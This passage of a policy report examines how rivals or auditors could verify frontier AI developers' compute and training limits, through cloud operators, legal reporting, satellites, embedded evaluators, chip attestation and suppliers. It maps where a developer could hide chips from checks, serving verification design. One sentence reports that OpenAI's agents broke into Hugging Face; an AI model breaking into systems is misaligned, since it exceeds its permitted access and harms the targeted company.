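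Anthropic also wants to depend less on suppliers that compete with it. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that it has struggled to get enough capacity from AWS, Google and Microsoft as they increasingly see it as a competitor. Anthropic told investors that these companies could also "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements. Cloud providers need the same insight to attest to its compute use. Moving work to sites where its rivals can't observe that use would protect Anthropic commercially but, perhaps unintentionally, prevent the companies best placed to attest to it from doing so.

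None of these motives requires Anthropic to run the control plane itself. It could get cheaper chips and faster construction while Fluidstack managed the servers and kept the records. The terms could also change during a lease. The chip leases last five years and some building and power agreements last 20, so a different company may run a site's second generation of chips.

### Three scenarios

The effect on coverage depends on both who runs the developers' new chips and how fast the developers grow. Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028, in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information. No comparable public series exists for OpenAI. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple in 2026, which would bring it to about 6 GW. The scenarios assume that OpenAI then adds 3 GW a year.

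| Assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fleet | 9.5 GW | 15 GW |
| OpenAI's fleet | 9 GW | 12 GW |
| All five developers | 38.5 GW | 56 GW |

The last row assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic keep the 48% share of the five developers' compute that they had at the end of 2025, and that a megawatt provides the same amount of compute at every developer. The calculation applies only the operator test and does not count chips that DeepMind, MSL or SpaceXAI rent from outside companies as covered. Meta's known cloud contracts would add less than two percentage points even if they were delivered in full.

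In the first scenario, suppliers keep running all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips. Fluidstack or another outside company runs the control plane at the Direct sites, and a cloud company does the same in Ohio.

In the second scenario, the developers run the chips at their new sites but leave existing clusters with the cloud companies. Anthropic runs half of its 4.5 GW of leased TPUs by the end of 2027 and all of them a year later. OpenAI runs no chips itself in 2027 but runs the first 800 MW in Ohio by the end of 2028.

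In the third scenario, OpenAI and Anthropic together run 60% of their chips at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2028, though both percentages are arbitrary.

| Scenario | Coverage at the end of 2027 | Coverage at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers keep running the chips | 48% | 48% |
| Developers run them at new sites | 42% | 39% |
| Developers run most of them | 19% | 12% |

For the second scenario at the end of 2028, the calculation is:

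(15 + 12 − 4.5 − 0.8) ÷ 56 ≈ 39%

The second scenario seems most likely because it fits reports that Anthropic will control the leased TPUs, but it may overstate how fast the change will happen. If only the 837 MW at the three sites with published capacities were running by the end of 2027, coverage would be 46%, not 42%.

The third scenario is hard to reach by 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to run about 20 GW themselves, but the leased TPUs and the first part of the Ohio site come to only 5.3 GW. Anthropic's agreement with AMD for more than $20 billion of chips would add only about 0.6 GW at the TPUs' cost per gigawatt. The rest would have to come from unannounced large sites or from developers taking over the control plane at clusters that cloud companies now run. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Microsoft run into 2033, and those to Amazon into 2036, so if it moved most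 of its work elsewhere, it would be paying for a lot of idle servers.

The results for individual developers differ more than the averages do. In the second scenario, outside companies run 76% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2027 and 70% a year later. For OpenAI, the share falls only from 100% to 93%. A rival that wanted to check Anthropic's promises would lose much more coverage than the drop from 48% to 39% suggests.

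Anthropic's figures also depend on an uncertain forecast of its growth. The Indian Express cites two people who expect Anthropic to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and say it aims to double that in 2027. If it reached only 7 GW, with the same 2.25 GW of leased TPUs, outside companies would run 68% of its compute at the end of 2027. Coverage across the five developers would hardly change, at 41%.

The assumption about the other three developers matters more. If OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster than their rivals and had 60% of the five developers' compute by the end of 2028, coverage in the second scenario would be 48%, the same as at the end of 2025. But the two developers would be running 5.3 GW themselves, enough to perform $10^{26}$ operations in less than a day at OpenAI's end-2025 efficiency.

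The unconfirmed plans could also change coverage. Every extra gigawatt that OpenAI or Anthropic ran itself would lower coverage at the end of 2028 by about 1.8 percentage points. The Theseus sites could lower it in this way, as could OpenAI's own campuses if OpenAI also ran the chips there.

Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end SpaceX's rental of chips to Anthropic on 90 days' notice during 2027. Ending it would lower coverage if Anthropic moved the work to TPUs that it runs itself and SpaceX used its chips for its own models, because neither set of chips would then have an outside operator to attest to its use. If SpaceX instead rented the chips to another outside company, it could still attest to that company's use.

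## Evidence for clusters that no outside operator can attest

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, MSL and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million H100e, nearly all of it in data centers that their parent companies run. No cloud operator can attest to that compute, and the sites where OpenAI and Anthropic may soon run their own chips would add to it. An auditor can still get evidence from the owner's legal filings, satellite images, people inside the company, the chips, and the firms that sold or financed the equipment. Most of this evidence is better for counting chips than for finding out how they were used.

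### Reports from whoever holds a cluster

The most direct remedy is a law that requires owners to report their clusters. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies, individuals or other entities that "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). They had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

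Because the cluster duty covered companies that "possess" a cluster, it would have applied to owned campuses, where a company trains its own models on its own chips. A separate part of the order would not have covered that training, because there is no customer to report. It would have required only cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model on their servers. The cluster duty would perhaps also have applied to both sides of a chip lease such as Anthropic's with Big Sky, since one company acquires the chips and the other possesses them.

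The order set a temporary threshold of $10^{20}$ operations per second, for machines in a single data center with a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. It didn't name a numerical precision. An H100 peaks at about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second at 8-bit precision, so:

$10^{20} \div (1.98 \times 10^{15}) \approx 50{,}500$ H100e

At 16-bit precision the chip is half as fast, so the threshold doubles to about 101,000 H100e. Nvidia also quotes speeds twice as high for "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Using those speeds would lower the 8-bit threshold to about 25,000. The owner of a 70,000 H100e cluster could therefore have argued either way about whether it had to report. Colossus 2 is above the threshold however it is calculated, since Epoch AI now puts that campus at 1.475 million H100e, 29 times the 8-bit threshold and 15 times the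 16-bit one.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau kept the $10^{20}$ figure but excluded sparsity, and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that the machines share a data center, so several linked campuses might have counted as one cluster.

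Under the proposal, a company would have notified the bureau every quarter if it had such a cluster, had trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. These denials could be the most useful part of the proposal for a promise *not* to train something, because a company that broke the promise would have to make a false statement to the government instead of staying quiet.

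The bureau thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which would cost little compared with a frontier cluster.

The proposal had two gaps. First, the bureau's list of questions covered the security of training, possession of the finished model and the results of safety tests, but not which cluster had hosted which run. (The list wasn't exhaustive, so the bureau could have asked.) Second, some clusters too small to be reported could still perform reportable runs. A cluster just below the threshold of 50,500 H100e could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 66 days at 35% utilization and 16-bit precision. Its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster, so the government would have had no inventory to check the report against.

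None of this is in force. The bureau sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, less than three months after the order. But President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and his Executive Order 14409 of 2026 relies on voluntary oversight. Two months before the rescission, the AI policy database AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

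Newer laws focus on models more than on clusters. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes $10^{25}$ training operations, and to document the compute, training time and energy they used. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. None of the three appears to require a developer to name the site of a training run.

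A revived cluster rule would put nearly all of the missing 3.2 million H100e into an official count. It wouldn't change the 48% estimate, because owners would still be reporting on their own clusters. Rivals wouldn't see the filings either, because the Defense Production Act, on which the bureau relied, forbids publishing them unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense. To verify a promise between companies, the government would have to check compliance itself or find a lawful way to share the filings with an auditor.

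### What satellites and permits can establish

An outsider can find large data centers without anyone's permission. Epoch AI combines high-resolution satellite images and permits with knowledge of how companies build these sites. Cooling equipment is a useful clue to a site's power capacity, since nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat that the owner has to remove. Epoch AI then estimates the compute from the power capacity and the likely type of chip.

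In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites in its database had 44% of the world's AI compute. The database has since grown to 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. The 44% should not be added to or compared with the 48% estimate of coverage, because it is a share of all AI compute, not of the five developers' compute.

Satellite evidence is strongest for the clusters that cloud providers are least able to attest to. Of the five campuses with the most compute in the database, two belong to a frontier developer's parent company. These are Colossus 2 and Meta's Prometheus campus, which has 770,000 H100e. A building that needs more than a gigawatt is hard to hide, even if it is fenced off and no outside contractors work there. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI has studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates has 7% of the capacity of Colossus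 2, or roughly 100,000 H100e.

But Epoch AI's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4 would put Colossus 2 anywhere between about 1.05 million and 2.07 million H100e. Chips equal to the difference could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a little over three days. If SpaceX left 37,000 H100e out of its declaration, enough for a run of that size in 90 days, they would make up only 2.5% of the campus, and nobody could detect the omission from overhead images.

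An entry in the database also doesn't show that the chips can work together. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and are usually less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them. A satellite image of a campus looks much the same whether the chips inside are training a model, serving users or out of service awaiting repair.

This evidence is most useful for finding sites that an owner has left off its list. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, which still gives an observer many months to notice one. A developer would find it easier to hide chips in an existing building, in a hall shared with other tenants, or across several small sites. A cluster of GB200 chips at the old 8-bit reporting threshold needs only about 42 MW, and the smallest sites in Epoch AI's database are a little under 50 MW. Epoch AI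 hadn't located 56% of world compute by September. Much of that compute presumably sits in ordinary cloud data centers and isn't secret, but the unlocated share is easily large enough to include a 42 MW cluster.

### People inside the developer

Someone who works inside a developer can try to find out what each computing job was for, which satellite images can't show. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

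Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

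METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. An attestation scheme would need at least the middle tier, where evaluators can publish without Anthropic's approval.

The ban on sharing architecture details could slightly complicate a compute check. Researchers often estimate the operations in a training run by multiplying six by the number of model parameters and the number of training tokens (pieces of text). If METR can't learn the number of parameters, it has to work from chip-hours instead. The restriction on customer data matters less at Anthropic, because counting compute doesn't require reading conversations.

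METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), the first report from this arrangement, shows how publication might work. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also says it considers compute and training information commercially sensitive.

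Redaction is a smaller problem when checking a compute limit than when judging risk, because there is less to interpret. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who can't see it has to trust METR's judgment. For a compute limit, METR could publish "the declared total matches the records we examined" without disclosing the total, and a rival would learn most of what it needed.

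OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The source code and monitoring systems might include the job records an auditor would want, though OpenAI chose the assessments to study how models behave and whether its safeguards work.

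The visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Checking a year-long promise would require someone there for the whole year, or records that OpenAI couldn't alter between visits.

The evaluation's scope is a more serious obstacle. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's agreement with METR, which lets METR set its own priorities "within the selected run", OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR could learn a lot about that run without learning whether OpenAI had another one. To check a limit on training, an evaluator has to start from a list of all the chips and find out what each was doing.

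Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, is harsher in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so a rival would at least know that something was missing.

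The workload is another concern. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Job logs are more orderly than AI agents' transcripts, but a large campus would produce a great many logs.

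The other problem is that the two developers that made these commitments, Anthropic and OpenAI, rent nearly all their compute, so outside companies can already count their chips. Evaluators there could report what each job is for, which cloud providers mostly can't see, but they would provide no evidence about the 52% of compute at the other three developers.

### Records signed by the chips

A chip can supply evidence about itself if it has a secret key that its owner can't extract. The simplest such evidence proves the chip's identity. An auditor sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the auditor checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. The owner can't replay an old answer because the number is new each time. If each chip has a different key, the owner also can't pass one chip off as two.

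NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service already does this much. An auditor could use such checks to count the chips on a campus without walking through it, provided the owner connected every server.

A signed usage record would be more informative. It would work roughly like this:

1. A counter inside the chip records how many operations it performs, or how long it is active.
2. At fixed intervals, the chip signs the reading together with the time and a serial number for the record.
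3. The owner sends the records to the auditor, who checks the signatures and looks for missing numbers in the sequence.
4. The auditor adds up the readings and compares the total with the owner's declaration.

The owner couldn't lower a reading without breaking its signature, or drop one without leaving a gap. But NVIDIA's signed check covers the chip's configuration, not the work it does. The ordinary telemetry that Fleet Intelligence collects passes through software on servers the owner controls, so an auditor would have to consider whether the owner could alter it there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case, that could enforce agreed rules as well as keep records. The processor was still a design when the paper appeared in 2025, and a scheme that required new hardware would leave out the chips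 developers have already installed.

Even perfect counters would give only a total for each chip, so an auditor checking a limit on individual runs would also need to know which chips worked on the same job.

The secret key should stay inside the chip, but whoever issues its certificate could also certify a fake key, and whoever signs the firmware could change how the counter works. Nvidia does both for its own chips. It is at least a separate company from SpaceX and Meta, though it depends on both as customers. An auditor could rely less on Nvidia by keeping its own list of certificates from the day the chips arrive and by having the firmware inspected.

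Google is the difficult case. If it issues the certificates for its own TPUs, anyone using the evidence from three-quarters of its fleet would have to trust Google. An outside body would have to hold or countersign those certificates before a rival could learn much about DeepMind from the records. Meta is closer to SpaceX's position because it buys its chips from Nvidia and AMD, but an auditor would need both manufacturers to cooperate.

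### Sellers, utilities, landlords and lenders

Companies that take no part in a training run can still have one accurate figure about it. The chip seller's is probably the most valuable, because the seller knows how many chips it shipped, of what type and to whom. Its sales records include chips that the owner has switched off, failed to enroll or moved to an undeclared site.

Suppose Nvidia's list has 600,000 GB200 chips for one developer, and the developer's declared sites account for 580,000. The missing 20,000 equal about 50,600 H100e, enough for $10^{26}$ operations in 66 days. A satellite estimate is far too imprecise to show a gap of 3% of the fleet, but comparing the two lists would make it obvious. The chips may be in storage or awaiting repair, and the auditor can ask to see them.

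The seller loses track of chips after the sale. Server makers and cloud companies are the first buyers of many chips, so the auditor may have to follow a chip through two or three companies. A developer could also buy from a reseller or rent through a subsidiary. For Google's TPUs, the designer and the owner are the same company.

Lenders that finance chips have a commercial reason to keep track of them. They may want regular inventories with serial numbers and locations, and may send their own inspectors. They would notice if a thousand servers disappeared, but have little reason to care what the servers compute. Their evidence is also incomplete, because a company that buys chips with its own cash has no lender.

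A utility can also check an owner's claim that half of a campus was idle for a month, because the meter should show the drop in power use. At Colossus 2, which has 1,246 MW of IT power, shutting down half the chips would cut demand by several hundred megawatts, too much for normal variation to hide over a month. The utility could therefore help verify a promised pause in which the chips stop running. If the owner moved other work onto the chips, the utility couldn't tell whether the training run had paused or continued. For power generated on site, a verifier would again need gas bills or emissions records instead.

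Landlords can do much the same at leased sites such as River Bend, and can also count the racks if the lease allows inspections. SpaceX owns the Colossus 2 site, so no landlord can provide this evidence there.

These companies can be more independent than an owner but less independent than a company with no ties to the developer, because they sell to the developer or have lent it money. Their contracts probably also contain confidentiality clauses. A developer that wanted rivals to believe its claims could waive those clauses in advance, which would be little burden and could happen within months.

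### How the options compare

| Evidence | Reach | Detail | Independence from the developer | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally required owner reports | Every cluster above the threshold in the country | Location and capacity, and possibly runs above a limit | Low, though a false report carries legal risk | About three months for a one-off survey, probably over a year for a permanent rule |
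| Satellites and permits | 44% of world AI compute in September 2026 | Size within a factor of about 1.4, and when a site opened | High | Already in use |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers that let them in | Potentially every job and its purpose | Moderate, because the developer sets access and redactions | One to two months at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Chip identity checks | Chips that the owner enrolls | Which chips exist and whether they are genuine | Good for bought chips, poor for Google's TPUs | Available now for Nvidia chips |
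| Signed usage records | Chips with suitable hardware | Operations or active time per chip | As for identity checks | Probably years |
| Sellers, utilities, landlords and lenders | Most purchased chips, and sites with outside power, owners or loans | Chip counts and electricity use | Moderate | Months, if contracts allow it |

No source in the table has both wide reach and good detail. The sources that can find a cluster without its owner's help reveal little about the work done there, and the evaluators who could describe that work see only what the owner connects to its internal systems. A useful pair should therefore combine a source that can establish that the list of chips is complete with one that can establish what those chips did.

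### A pair for Colossus 2

For Colossus 2, the best evidence would probably come from combining embedded evaluators with chip identity checks, using Nvidia's sales list as the starting inventory. Satellite imagery can't replace the chip checks, even though it needs no cooperation, because an estimate that could be wrong by hundreds of thousands of H100e can't support a limit of $10^{26}$ operations.

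Suppose SpaceX promises not to train any model with more than $10^{26}$ operations during 2027. If every chip at Colossus 2 were a GB200, the campus would have about 583,000 of them. Nvidia gives the auditor a list of the chips it shipped, and the auditor checks each chip's identity by having it sign a random number. The evaluators then use SpaceX's job schedules and network records to establish which chips worked together, on what and for how long. They pay most attention to chips that respond to the identity check but appear in no schedule.

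The check would fail if about 3,600 GB200 chips, or 0.6% of the campus, went missing. At 35% utilization, that many chips (about 9,200 H100e) could perform $10^{26}$ operations in a year. Repairs alone might keep that many offline, so SpaceX would have to log each faulty chip and keep it for inspection or return it to Nvidia. With a limit of $10^{27}$ operations, the check could tolerate 6% of the chips missing, which looks much more practical.

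Anthropic rents part of the campus. If SpaceX's evaluators worked under terms like METR's at Anthropic, they could not see customer data, including Anthropic's. They could count the chips Anthropic rents without examining its jobs, and compare the count with Anthropic's invoices. Evaluators inside Anthropic could then check the jobs. If the same organization worked at both companies, it could also spot chips that each company attributed to the other.

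SpaceX would have to agree to all of this, including enrolling its servers in an identity check and letting evaluators see its schedules and choose the runs themselves. If it agreed only to the evaluators, they could describe the jobs on SpaceX's systems but couldn't rule out a separate cluster. With only the identity checks, an auditor could count the chips accurately but couldn't tell what they were training.

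If rivals accepted the pair as equivalent to an outside operator, and it also covered SpaceXAI's other sites, coverage would rise from 48% to about 58% of the end-2025 total. The same arrangement would add another 16 percentage points at Meta and 26 at Google DeepMind, but the identity checks at Google DeepMind would depend on certificates for chips that Google designs, owns and uses itself.
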